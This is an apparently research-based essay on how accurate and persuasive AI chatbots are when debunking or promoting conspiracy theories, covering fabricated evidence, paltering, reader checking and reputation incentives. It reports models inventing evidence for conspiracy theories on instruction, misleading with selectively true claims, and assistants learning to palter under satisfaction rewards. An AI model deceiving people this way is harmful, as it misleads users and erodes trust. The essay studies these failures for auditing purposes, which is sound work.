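In a fourth experiment with 1,272 participants, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced models available at the time, from different developers. The models had their normal safeguards and, as in the first two experiments, were allowed to invent evidence. The table gives the results for the promoting condition, and its second column shows how often each model tried to promote the theory.

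| Model | Tried to promote | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |

With the same kind of prompt, 22.8% of standard GPT-4o's claims had been false. Three of the four newer models made far more false claims, so greater capability didn't make them more truthful when they were allowed to lie. They may have followed the prompt more thoroughly, and their replies were about twice as long. An auditor who knew only that a chatbot ran on "a leading model from early 2026" could hardly predict its error rate when it was allowed to lie.

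By contrast, when GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Its figure of 3.6% therefore comes from relatively few claims, because the study counts only those that support the assigned side. Some of these claims were probably concessions, such as that a government really had kept certain records secret. The figure shows that GPT-5.2 didn't fabricate much evidence for conspiracy theories, but it doesn't measure how accurately the model promotes them.

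Among the three models that followed the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of false claims and the largest average persuasive effect, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share and the smallest effect. This is weak evidence because there are only three models and they differ in many other ways, but it fits the by-product explanation better than the idea that lies are especially convincing.

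Google also upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while the researchers were collecting data, so the row for Gemini combines two models, although the researchers had not chosen to switch. The same could happen to a debunking chatbot that uses a company's model over the internet, leaving its last audit out of date.

### From no false claims to 4.5%

The 4.5% for standard GPT-4o in the debunking condition is worse than the result of the 2024 fact-check, which found no false claims among 128. But the two figures come from very different audits, so the difference doesn't by itself show that debunking chatbots had become less accurate.

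| | 2024 fact-check | 2026 automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| Instructions about truth | None | Permission to invent evidence |
| Checker | One professional fact-checker | Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a language model with web search |
| Meaning of "false" | The fact-checker chose "false" over "true" or "misleading" | A score below 40 out of 100 |
| Claims | 128, from "representative example conversations" in 11 major groups of theories | Specific claims supporting the debunking side, from all conversations |
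| Participants | Believers | People who were unsure |
| Length | Three rounds | Up to ten messages from the participant |

Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If 4.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims had been false, a random sample of 128 independent claims would have had only about a 0.3% chance of containing no false ones. That chance rises to about 6% if the sample is reduced to about 62, as in the earlier calculation, to allow for similar claims within conversations. But the 2024 claims were not a random sample, and they did not cover the unclassified theories.

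The automated check also left out truisms and vague statements. If the 2024 claims included them, this would make the 2026 figure look worse by comparison.

The checker could account for much of the remaining difference between the two audits. Suppose that Sonar Pro catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones, the same invented rates as in the earlier example. If it flags 4.5% of claims, the true error rate is about 1.9%. A sample of 128 independent claims with no errors found can't rule out a true error rate of 2.3%, so both audits could be right even if the chatbots were equally accurate.

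The 2026 results give some sign that false alarms matter. The share of claims rated false was 4.5% when GPT-4o debunked with permission to lie, 4.0% when it debunked under the truth constraint, and 3.6% for GPT-5.2 in the promoting condition. These figures are within a percentage point of one another despite the different prompts and, in one case, a different model and task. Some of this similarity may arise because the checker would flag a few per cent of claims however accurate the chatbot was. The models could also have had similar error rates.

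A direct test would be fairly easy because the 2024 conversations are available online. Someone could extract their specific claims in the same way as in 2026 and give them to the same checker, Sonar Pro. If it flagged about 4% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims as well, the rise since 2024 would mostly be due to the method. Professional fact-checkers could then check the flagged claims from both years, without knowing which model had made them, to find out how many were false.

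## True claims that support a false conclusion

Professional fact-checkers could count a chatbot's false claims exactly and still not know whether it had misled anyone, because they check claims one at a time, while readers combine them to draw a conclusion. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of slanted reporting, cites a conservative German newspaper's report on a poll in which "only half" of people considered the political programmes of the public broadcaster ARD balanced, while 22% thought they leaned left. Readers could easily conclude that the public shares the common conservative complaint about ARD, although more than twice as many people called the programmes balanced as called them left-leaning. A fact-checker who looked up the two figures would have no reason to mark either as false.

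Mistaken reasoning can also lead people to a true conclusion. In one conversation studied in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to talk a participant into the correct answer. Auditors therefore have to check the accuracy of the argument separately from the accuracy of its claims.

### Paltering, lying and selecting evidence

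Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, break a lie into three parts: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener ends up believing something untrue. Someone who palters also intends to deceive and leaves the listener with a false belief, but uses words that are not literally false. They imagine one of themselves, a tournament bridge player, saying that he reached the finals of a world championship without mentioning that 10% of pairs do. They suspect that paltering does more harm in total than lying, because it is harder to detect and people who get caught can say they were misunderstood.

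*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression, which also distinguishes it from keeping quiet. In one of the paper's experiments, participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A seller who never mentions this is lying by omission, while one who is asked about problems and replies that the car started perfectly last week in freezing weather is paltering. Of 65 executives in a pilot study, 80% considered their own paltering honest, but in a later experiment its targets judged it to be as unethical as making false statements.

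Every argument leaves something out, but a chatbot's omission is misleading if the missing facts would change the reader's conclusion. *Beware of deception* (2023) similarly defines half-truths as partly true statements that intentionally omit details that would significantly alter their meaning. A chatbot discussing the imaginary Harrow Bridge can leave out which instrument the engineers used to measure the cable, but if nobody tested for explosives, it should say so.

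Schauer and Zeckhauser's definition of paltering excludes people who mislead by accident, so it is unclear whether a language model can palter. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. When researchers instruct a model to promote a false theory, they give it such an outcome to pursue. In an ordinary debunking dialogue, a misleading omission may only reflect a gap in what the model learned. An auditor can record the false impression in both cases without deciding what the model intended.

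A model can also slant an account without leaving anything out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. Each model wrote a neutral summary and another that served an institution's goal, such as selling a financial product. The models rarely dropped the unfavourable facts. They mostly moved favourable ones forward and changed the wording, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". A debunking chatbot has far more than six facts to choose from, so it may leave out more than these models did. The benchmark also did not measure how the texts affected readers.

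### A true denial from 1998

On 21 January 1998, the television journalist Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about rumours of an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. According to the transcript quoted by Rogers and colleagues, Lehrer asked whether it was true that Clinton had had no sexual relationship with her, and Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship – that is accurate." An official investigation later reported that they had had a sexual relationship, which had ended months before the interview.

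A claim-level audit would have to rate this denial true, because Clinton used the present tense. But most viewers presumably took him to mean that there had never been a relationship, and they would have dropped that conclusion as soon as they learned the fact he left out. The reply would therefore get a perfect score for claim-level accuracy even though it supports a false conclusion. A careless extractor might have accidentally caught the deception by rewriting the reply as "Clinton had no sexual relationship with Lewinsky". The fact-checker would have rated that claim false, but Clinton never made it in this exchange.

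On the day of the interview, an outside auditor couldn't have known the missing fact. They could only have noticed that Clinton used the present tense to answer Lehrer's question about the past. Argument-level ratings may therefore change when new records come out, even though every claim remains true. Debunking chatbots face this problem whenever they rely on official denials, because they can quote a denial accurately and still pass on the false impression it gives.

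### Promoting conspiracy theories with mostly true claims

Costello and colleagues (2026) suggest that GPT-4o misled people with true statements ("paltering") when told to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.55 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.51 to 6.58). When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the unconstrained standard model's and 57% as large as that of the version without safeguards.

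The researchers also looked at the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average veracity scores in each experiment.

| Version of GPT-4o | Conversations in the top quarter | Rise in belief, top quarter | Rise in belief, all promoting conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 132 | 10.7 | 13.6 |
| Standard | 97 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Standard, truth constraint | 94 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

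The model evidently didn't need many false claims to be persuasive. However, the researchers did this analysis post hoc, without registering it in advance. They also call all results from the truth-constrained experiment exploratory because they didn't register that experiment separately, although they settled on the new prompt before collecting any data.

Even under the truth constraint, the checker flagged about two claims as false for every three promoting conversations, with about 12 relevant claims per conversation. The top quarter also wasn't a random selection. One common topic was the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is much easier to support with true claims than a flat Earth. The most accurate conversations may have been about the most plausible theories, where a rise in belief would be less worrying.

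The rise also has a more charitable explanation. The participants had said that they were uncertain, and new, true evidence should change an uncertain person's mind a little. Keeping 64% of the standard model's effect means a rise of roughly eight points. If the belief ratings are treated as probabilities, someone who starts at 50% should move to about 58% after learning facts that are 1.4 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Many suggestive facts probably meet that standard, such as an agency's refusal to release its records.

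This explanation is compatible with paltering, because a biased selection of facts can mislead a reasonable person. The instruction to promote the theory favored such a selection. The study's checker rated nearly all the theories false, so most people whose belief rose were moving away from the truth. But the researchers inferred paltering from the accuracy of the claims and the change in belief. They don't report checking which important facts the model left out.

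An experiment could test this directly by giving participants the missing facts after the conversation, without telling them that the chatbot had misled them. If belief returned to its starting point, the omissions would explain why it rose. The corrective conversations in the 2026 study came close to this test, but they focused on false claims, and participants first had to confirm that they had probably been exposed to some. Paltering seems likely in many of the truth-constrained conversations, but nobody knows how many.

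### When the debunking chatbot leaves out the true part

The same standard applies to chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. Suppose the developer in the Harrow Bridge case didn't blow up the bridge but did bribe two council members to sell him the land, and that a court convicted all three. A chatbot could accurately describe the corroded cable without mentioning the bribery. The believer would be right to give up the story about explosives, but might also conclude that the developer had done nothing wrong.

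A chatbot can also present an open question as settled. If nobody tested the wreckage for explosives, corrosion may still be by far the best explanation, but the chatbot should say both that there is no evidence of an explosion and that the investigators never looked for residue. Mentioning the missing test might make the chatbot slightly less persuasive, so a model prompted only to persuade may leave it out.

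Nobody appears to have measured how often debunking dialogues mislead in these ways, but Costello and colleagues' figures show that they could. The study's checker rated about 2% of participants' theories true. In the first three experiments, roughly 27 people would therefore have talked to a chatbot instructed to argue against a theory that the checker rated true.

The truth constraint doesn't seem to have made the model much more reluctant to do this. In the truth-constrained experiment, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of promoting conversations but failed to argue against it in only 0.5% of debunking conversations, or about two out of roughly 400. The checker rated 6% to 11% of theories something other than false, depending on the experiment, which would be 25 to 45 of the debunking conversations. The model therefore seems to have argued against nearly all of these theories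 too. It may have conceded some points later, since the researchers judged compliance from its first substantive reply.

Belief ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because participants rated a single sentence summarizing their theory. Someone who stopped believing only in the explosion could give the same rating as someone who also stopped believing in the bribery. Researchers could ask separately about the documented part of a theory and count a drop in that belief as harm.

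### How to audit the whole argument

An argument-level audit starts with the conclusion the conversation implies. The auditor can ask several people to read the Harrow Bridge dialogue and write down what they now believe, because an expert might read it more narrowly than an ordinary reader. If they report several conclusions, such as that nobody blew up the bridge and that the developer behaved properly, the auditor should assess each one separately.

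The next step is to list the strongest facts that the chatbot left out. One researcher could look for facts that favour the theory and another for facts against it, so that the list doesn't depend on one person's sympathies. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) describes software that may help. It compares articles about the same event and looks for important statements that one of them omits, though it can raise a false alarm when an article makes the same point in different words. An auditor could also ask the model for a neutral account to compare with its persuasive one, as Giannouris and colleagues do, but a fact the model never learned would be missing from both.

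An expert then judges whether a fair reader would change their mind on learning the missing facts. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, discuss a similar proposal in which an evaluator questions a model about its doubtful statements. One suggested question is whether the evaluator would "significantly change" their mind after researching the topic independently for a day. For the bridge, the expert would probably say that the bribery convictions don't change a reader's view of the explosion but completely change their view of the developer. Where the answer is less obvious, the auditor can show the missing facts to real readers and measure any change in their beliefs.

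Finally, the auditor rates the whole conversation on each conclusion, for example as sound, overstated or misleading. The bridge dialogue would be sound on the cause of the collapse but misleading about the developer. Auditors should publish these ratings and the list of missing facts next to the claim-level results, so that readers can disagree with the expert.

### How reliably people and models spot it

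Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the best available test of such judgements in *Machine Bullshit*. They showed people 30 answers by AI assistants, mostly recommending products or services, and ten people judged whether each one contained paltering. The raters hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement with the same reference points as kappa) of 0.11. A language model judging the same answers matched the majority on 70% of them, compared with 90% when judging whether they contained unverified claims. On the easier answers, where at least 80% of people agreed about paltering, the model matched the majority every time.

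Giving the raters better information might improve these results. They saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, although in some scenarios the assistant had been given facts that the user didn't have. A misleading omission is very hard to recognize without knowing what was left out, which is a good reason to list the omitted facts before anyone rates the conversation.

Adding raters would also help, but it is expensive. If an alpha of 0.11 is treated as the reliability of one rater, then by a standard formula the average of ten raters would have a reliability of about 0.55, and reaching 0.8 would take about 33 raters. This assumes that raters disagree at random, but some may have a stricter idea of what counts as misleading.

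Auditors can't avoid the problem by concentrating on false and unsupported claims. Liang and colleagues also studied shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a particular filter. The trained model recommended the cheapest vacuum, saying that it "may meet" the requirement but not that its filter type was unknown. After the training, the automated judge found paltering much more often, and paltering was associated with worse purchases than unverified claims were. The exact figures are uncertain because the judge was only modestly accurate. A debunking chatbot rewarded for changing minds could also learn to palter.

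Nobody appears to have tested the four-step audit on debunking dialogues. A first test could use old theories whose records are well known, such as those about MK Ultra. Researchers could write balanced accounts, remove one decisive fact from half of them, and see how often experts, ordinary readers and language models spot the misleading ones.

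## Whether readers notice false evidence

Participants in a debunking dialogue have a few minutes and the text on the screen, while an auditor can spend an afternoon looking up everything in one conversation. How much harm false evidence does to participants depends on whether they can recognize it when asked to, whether they check it without being asked, and whether it persuades them less than true evidence. The answers may differ, since someone could be able to expose an invented report but never look it up, or could notice a wrong date and still change their mind because the rest of the argument is good.

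### Judging an answer when asked

In their 2026 study of debunking and promotion, Costello and colleagues did not ask participants which of the chatbot's claims were true. The closest large experiment concerns search engines. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and the researchers combined the ratings into one measure of trust.

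Some participants saw answers with reference links, and the researchers randomly varied whether the links were valid or false (broken, invalid or hallucinated). Links raised trust equally whether or not they were valid. This test was fairly sensitive because it compared each person's ratings of answers with valid links to their ratings of answers with false ones.

The experiment shows that false references did not reduce trust in an answer, but it does not show that people thought the references were genuine. A participant could have noticed a dead link and reasonably decided that the answer was accurate anyway. Li and Aral varied the evidence attached to an answer, but a debunking chatbot can also get the answer itself wrong.

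A much smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students rarely used the references. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, where they moved the mouse over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. However, satisfaction isn't a judgement of accuracy, and 12 students are too few to show how often other readers use references.

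Expertise may not help much if the expert isn't looking for fabrication. When Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, 80% of the 30 peer reviewers who answered said they had never suspected a fake reference in a paper they were reviewing, and 76.7% did not check references thoroughly. But 41% of the 75 respondents who used AI tools said they came across hallucinated citations "often" or "very often". So researchers notice them in a chatbot's output, where they have reason to expect them. The survey was small, and people may not remember or admit how little they check.

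A good detection experiment would also have to measure how often people doubt true claims. Suppose a reader doubts 70% of false claims but also 30% of true ones. If the error rates the automated checker found for standard GPT-4o with permission to lie are right, only about 10% of this reader's doubts would be justified when the model debunked a theory, and about 40% when it promoted one. Warning people that chatbots make things up might therefore help them catch more false claims without making them better at telling false claims from true ones.

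### How often people open the sources

Surveys suggest that a large minority of people regularly check what AI tells them. In the Reuters Institute's six-country *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI-generated search answers said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

In the institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to the original sites, according to the journalism network GIJN. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* cites the same report but gives 4%, which is a share of all respondents in 27 markets. The two figures are consistent because only about 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%.

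A British survey by Ipsos found a lower rate, with only one in four ChatGPT users saying they clicked through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). An association of online publishers launched the study, and publishers have an interest in showing that chatbots keep readers away from their sites.

Recorded behaviour reflects less well on readers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from March 2024 in which 303 people asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences, with zero, one or five citations depending on the group. Each citation appeared only as a number, and hovering over it showed a web address.

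Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), but 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) hovered over one at least once. This may explain much of the gap between surveys and recorded behaviour, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they sometimes check.

Hovering also checks very little. It would expose a cookery site cited for a claim about taxes, but not a real report that the chatbot misrepresents. To discover that the chatbot had left out the words "up to" when citing the report on the imaginary Harrow Bridge, a reader would have to open the report and get to page 61.

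Chatbot users don't always follow links to check facts. According to The Decoder, 44% of those who click through do so for that reason. Li and Aral found that people who trusted the AI's answers more clicked more but spent less time evaluating the answers. But in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Some people apparently follow links out of interest and others out of suspicion, so the number of clicks is a poor measure of how carefully people read.

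None of these studies involved debunking dialogues, where the rate could be higher or lower. To check a claim, participants in the 2024 experiments would have had to leave a paid survey and run their own search, but a believer has a stronger reason to check than a student reading about why leaves change colour. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that much of the research on how people assess AI answers uses general-knowledge questions rather than everyday users' personal queries.

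### Trust in irrelevant citations

If few people open a source, it may affect readers mainly by being visible. *When Should I Trust This?* describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in the answers they gave with an AI's help, and seemed to make the AI more credible. Ding and colleagues tested whether the sources had to be relevant. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, they replaced the real web addresses with ones from other participants' questions.

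Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, the researchers found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations and by 0.27 points compared with random ones. They concluded that citations increase trust even when they are random.

The regression supports this only weakly. By subtraction, random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives a standard error of about 0.1, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated the ten ratings from each participant as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

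The lower trust in random citations is puzzling too. Participants who never hovered over a number couldn't have known that the address behind it was irrelevant. If participants checked about a tenth of the answers, trust in those answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points to lower the overall average by 0.27. But checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. So most of the gap probably came from chance differences between the two groups of participants. If so, irrelevant citations raised trust about as much as relevant ones, as Li and Aral found with a far larger sample.

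Two of the smaller results fit this explanation. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one (8.17 compared with 8.10), although people who saw five were more likely to check at least one of them. Participants who checked a random, irrelevant citation also did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less.

These experiments used short answers from 2024 models, and readers may have grown warier since. But models still cite sources that don't support their claims, so a debunking chatbot could gain trust by adding links that nobody opens. Showing readers how confident the AI is isn't an easy remedy, because when Li and Aral coloured the text to do this, people trusted the answers less whether the confidence was high or low.

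### Stronger arguments from the less accurate side

Costello and colleagues measured persuasion directly. In their first two experiments, GPT-4o made far more false claims when promoting a theory than when debunking one, but participants rated the promoting AI more favourably. The table gives the average ratings from the first experiment, which had 1,092 participants. The last two columns give the gap between the conditions in standard deviations, where a positive number means participants rated the promoting AI higher.

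| What participants rated | Promoting | Debunking | Gap, first experiment | Gap, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Information they had not heard before (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The gaps are modest, and all are statistically significant except those for bias. In the first experiment, a person who had talked to the promoting AI would have rated the arguments higher than a person from the other condition about 59% of the time, leaving ties aside.

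According to one sentence in the paper's pooled analysis, participants instead rated the debunking AI higher. This conflicts with the abstract, the discussion and the separate results of the first two experiments. Those two experiments included nearly half of the 3,996 participants, so participants in the other experiments would have had to rate the debunking AI higher by a similar margin to cancel out their ratings. According to an earlier version of the paper, participants in the third experiment still rated the promoting AI slightly higher on new information and collaboration, so only the fourth experiment could have reversed the result. The sentence is therefore probably an error, such as a reversed sign, but this is a guess. The supplementary tables of ratings should settle the question. Until someone checks the text against them, the results of the separate experiments are safer to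 cite.

Belief changed by similar amounts in both directions, and debunking worked about as well with the less accurate version of GPT-4o as with the standard one. The researchers recruited participants for the two versions separately, so the comparison between versions is weaker than a randomized one. Still, the additional false claims did not appear to make the chatbot much less persuasive.

Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants in the debunking condition moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7% in the promoting condition. Part of this difference may come from the 0-to-100 scale. Participants started between 25 and 75, averaging 55. Only those at 60 or below could rise 40 points, and only those at 40 or above could fall 40, so probably more people had room for a large fall.

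Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on the posts. Participants may have held the suspicions it raised less firmly than their ratings suggest, or they may have been reluctant to be seen spreading one.

### Could participants have judged the evidence?

Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check the truth of an AI's claims during a conversation. The ratings support this less strongly than they first appear to, because the two conditions differed in more than accuracy.

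Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible. The promoting AI agreed with their suspicions, and the debunking AI contradicted them. People tend to find agreement more pleasant, so they may rate the arguments of an AI that agrees with them higher, whether or not its evidence is sound. The researchers suggest this may be why the debunking AI seemed more adversarial.

The promoting AI could also get a higher rating for new information by making things up. Someone who is unsure about a famous conspiracy theory has probably heard the official account already, so an accurate debunking would repeat some of what they know, while invented evidence is nearly always new to them. The abstract's phrase "more informative" makes the result sound more like praise than it was.

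The truth-constrained experiment helps separate the effect of agreement from that of false evidence, because the instruction to be truthful brought the two sides much closer in accuracy. If participants had preferred the promoting AI only because of its invented evidence, the preference should have nearly disappeared. According to the earlier version of the paper, some of the promoting AI's advantages shrank, but it kept a small lead. So agreement, or something else about arguing for the theory, probably explains part of the higher ratings, and false evidence may explain some of the rest.

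The bias ratings are better evidence that participants missed the false claims. Someone who caught a chatbot inventing documents to support a theory would probably call it biased, yet the ratings hardly differed between the two conditions. This evidence is still indirect, because participants could have noticed the false claims and thought the chatbot was careless rather than biased.

The experiments also can't show whether participants were unable to judge the evidence or just didn't try. Nobody told them to look for errors before the conversation or paid them for finding any, and the conversations were short. A more cautious conclusion would be that people who aren't looking for false evidence give little sign of noticing it. That is still worrying, because most people who use a chatbot outside an experiment aren't looking for it either.

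Researchers could test the stronger conclusion by offering half of the participants money for each false claim they identified. They could let some of them search the web, and count the true claims they wrongly challenged as well as the false ones they caught. A quicker test could use the existing conversations, which are online. If participants questioned claims that the checker rated false more often than they questioned other claims, they noticed something was wrong, even if they still changed their minds.

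### After the correction

Participants in the promoting condition did not leave the experiment believing the false evidence. Costello and colleagues first told them on screen that the AI might have misled them, and checked that they understood. A second AI rebutted the false claims in a new conversation, and participants then rated the theory again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its level just after the promoting conversation and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. People were evidently still willing to listen to counterevidence after an AI had persuaded them of something false.

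But participants who talked to a debunking AI from the start ended with even lower belief, 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. Hearing the false case first seems to have left belief about six points higher in one experiment and ten in the other, even after a correction. The comparison isn't exact, because the correcting AI focused on the errors in the previous conversation, while the debunking AI could argue against the whole theory. Still, the correction may not have removed all the effects of the false evidence, even though belief ended below its starting level.

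Some of the fall may also reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. Before answering the same question for the third time, they read that the AI had given them false information and confirmed that they understood this. The researchers had given no similar cue when the promoting AI raised their belief.

If a chatbot invents evidence for an ordinary user, no researcher explains a few minutes later that it was false, and no second AI is given the transcript and the first one's instructions to correct it. The user would have to become suspicious on their own and look for a correction, but research on citations suggests that few people check a source even when it is one click away. They might come across a general article that refutes the theory, but it probably won't mention the particular document the chatbot made up.

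The experiment also can't show how long the false belief would have lasted, because the researchers, for good ethical reasons, corrected everyone in the promoting condition straight away. The only long follow-up of such conversations comes from the 2024 debunking experiments, in which the fall in belief lasted at least two months. If promoting conversations persuade people in much the same way, an uncorrected belief could last as long.

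## Whether a record of accuracy makes a persuader safer or more dangerous

Readers who don't notice false evidence may rely on a chatbot's reputation instead. If fact-checkers have found nearly all of its past claims true, it seems reasonable to believe the next one. But that reputation would also help anyone who wanted to mislead people, and it could make readers less careful.

### The case for each side

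Accuracy arguably makes a persuasive chatbot safer because people already ask chatbots about conspiracy theories, and the fewer false claims they read, the fewer they can believe. Outsiders can also measure a chatbot's accuracy much more easily than a company's motives. If people trust accurate chatbots and abandon the others, developers have a commercial reason to reduce errors.

In 2024, Costello and colleagues wrote that language models could provide accurate information at scale. They suggested adding debunking to search engines and creating AI-run accounts that reply to social media posts spreading a conspiracy theory. In their 2026 study, Costello and colleagues added that developers could constrain capable models to be accurate in both their individual claims and the conclusions they argue for.

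A record of accuracy may also make a chatbot more dangerous, because people check a trusted source less and are more likely to miss the errors it still makes. Nor does the record guarantee future accuracy, since whoever controls the chatbot can change its behaviour. An accurate chatbot with millions of users would be very effective at spreading one important lie, because hardly anyone would expect it.

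The same researchers provide some of the evidence for this side, warning that companies, or people who write prompts for their models, could mislead the public "without harming user trust". The argument that a good record would make such misuse worse comes instead from economists who study reputation.

Both cases could be right, because the first is mostly about accidental errors and the second is mostly about deliberate deception.

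### When readers stop checking

For accidental errors, the two effects of a good record can be compared with a short formula:

unnoticed errors = error rate × share of claims left unchecked

The formula assumes that readers catch every error they check for. The table applies it to two hypothetical chatbots that become more accurate, while their users come to trust them and almost stop checking.

| | Error rate | Claims checked | Unnoticed errors |
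|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, before | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Chatbot A, after | 1% | 2% | 0.98% |
| Chatbot B, before | 3% | 70% | 0.9% |
| Chatbot B, after | 1% | 2% | 0.98% |

Chatbot A's users are much better off, but Chatbot B's users are slightly worse off, even though it makes only a third as many errors, because they used to catch most of its mistakes.

An improvement can't backfire in this way if the new error rate is below the old rate of unnoticed errors. Chatbot A's new error rate is 1% and its users used to miss 5%, so they would be better off even if they stopped checking. Chatbot B's users used to miss 0.9%, so they would need to keep checking at least 10% of claims to avoid being worse off.

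Most readers probably check too little for a drop in checking to matter. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues described in the previous section, people hovered over a citation in about 10% of cited answers. If checking fell from 10% to 2%, the share of unchecked claims would rise only from 90% to 98%, and cutting the error rate by a little over 8% would offset that rise. If errors fell as much as chatbot B's did, unnoticed errors would drop from 2.7% to 0.98% of claims. The danger is greater for people who check a lot, such as journalists who use a chatbot for background research.

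Aviation safety specialists have long worried about a similar problem, which they call complacency. Someone who has watched an automatic system work perfectly for months may be slow to notice when it fails. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time evaluating them, which fits this pattern but doesn't show that a good record caused the trust.

Trust can also fall when people see a machine make a mistake. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and other research in which they judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's. Harsh judgement would keep trust in line with accuracy only if people noticed the mistakes.

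The formula leaves out how many people use the chatbot. If chatbot A's improvement attracted more than about five times as many conversations, the total number of unnoticed errors would rise. That could leave the public worse informed, depending on where the new users would otherwise have looked. Someone who would have gone to a believers' forum might still be better off using the chatbot.

### An adviser who tells the truth for now

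Deliberate deception is harder to analyse because an accurate adviser may be planning to lie later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser therefore has a reason to behave like an honest one for a while.

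The theory is also partly reassuring. It explains how people can maintain long-term arrangements without binding contracts, since a good reputation is worth protecting. But Sobel describes situations in which an adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation.

A simple calculation, which is not Sobel's, shows when this might happen. Suppose a chatbot's operator earns one unit from each conversation as long as people trust the chatbot, and the business has a 95% chance of continuing after each conversation. The expected value of all future conversations is then 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 units. If exposure would end all trust, a lie is profitable when the extra gain from it exceeds 19 units multiplied by the chance of exposure.

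| Chance that someone exposes the lie | Gain above which the lie pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19 units |
| 10% | 1.9 units |
| 2% | 0.38 units |

If a good record leads people to check less, it also makes lying less risky for the operator. An operator would gain little from lying about the moon landings, but a false story about a candidate in the week before an election could be worth a great deal. The gain needed to make lying worthwhile also falls if the operator expects to close soon. With only a 50% chance of continuing after each conversation, future conversations are worth one unit instead of 19.

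### What 128 true claims can establish

The 2024 fact-check can illustrate how much a record reveals about honesty. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that all 128 claims were true and that the fact-checker made no mistakes. Suppose also that, before seeing the results, a reader thinks the source is equally likely to be one that never makes a false claim or one that lies at random in 1% of its claims.

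The honest source would certainly produce 128 true claims. The occasional liar would do so with probability 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. The reader's probability that the source is honest therefore rises from 50% to only 1 / (1 + 0.28), or about 78%. Reaching 99% would take about 457 true claims. The table repeats the calculation for two other kinds of liar.

| Possible liar | Chance of 128 true claims | Odds, honest source to liar |
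|---|---|---|
| Lies in 5% of claims | 0.1% | 99.9 to 0.1 |
| Lies in 1% of claims | 28% | 78 to 22 |
| Lies only when the stakes are high, and none of the 128 claims had high stakes | 100% | 50 to 50 |

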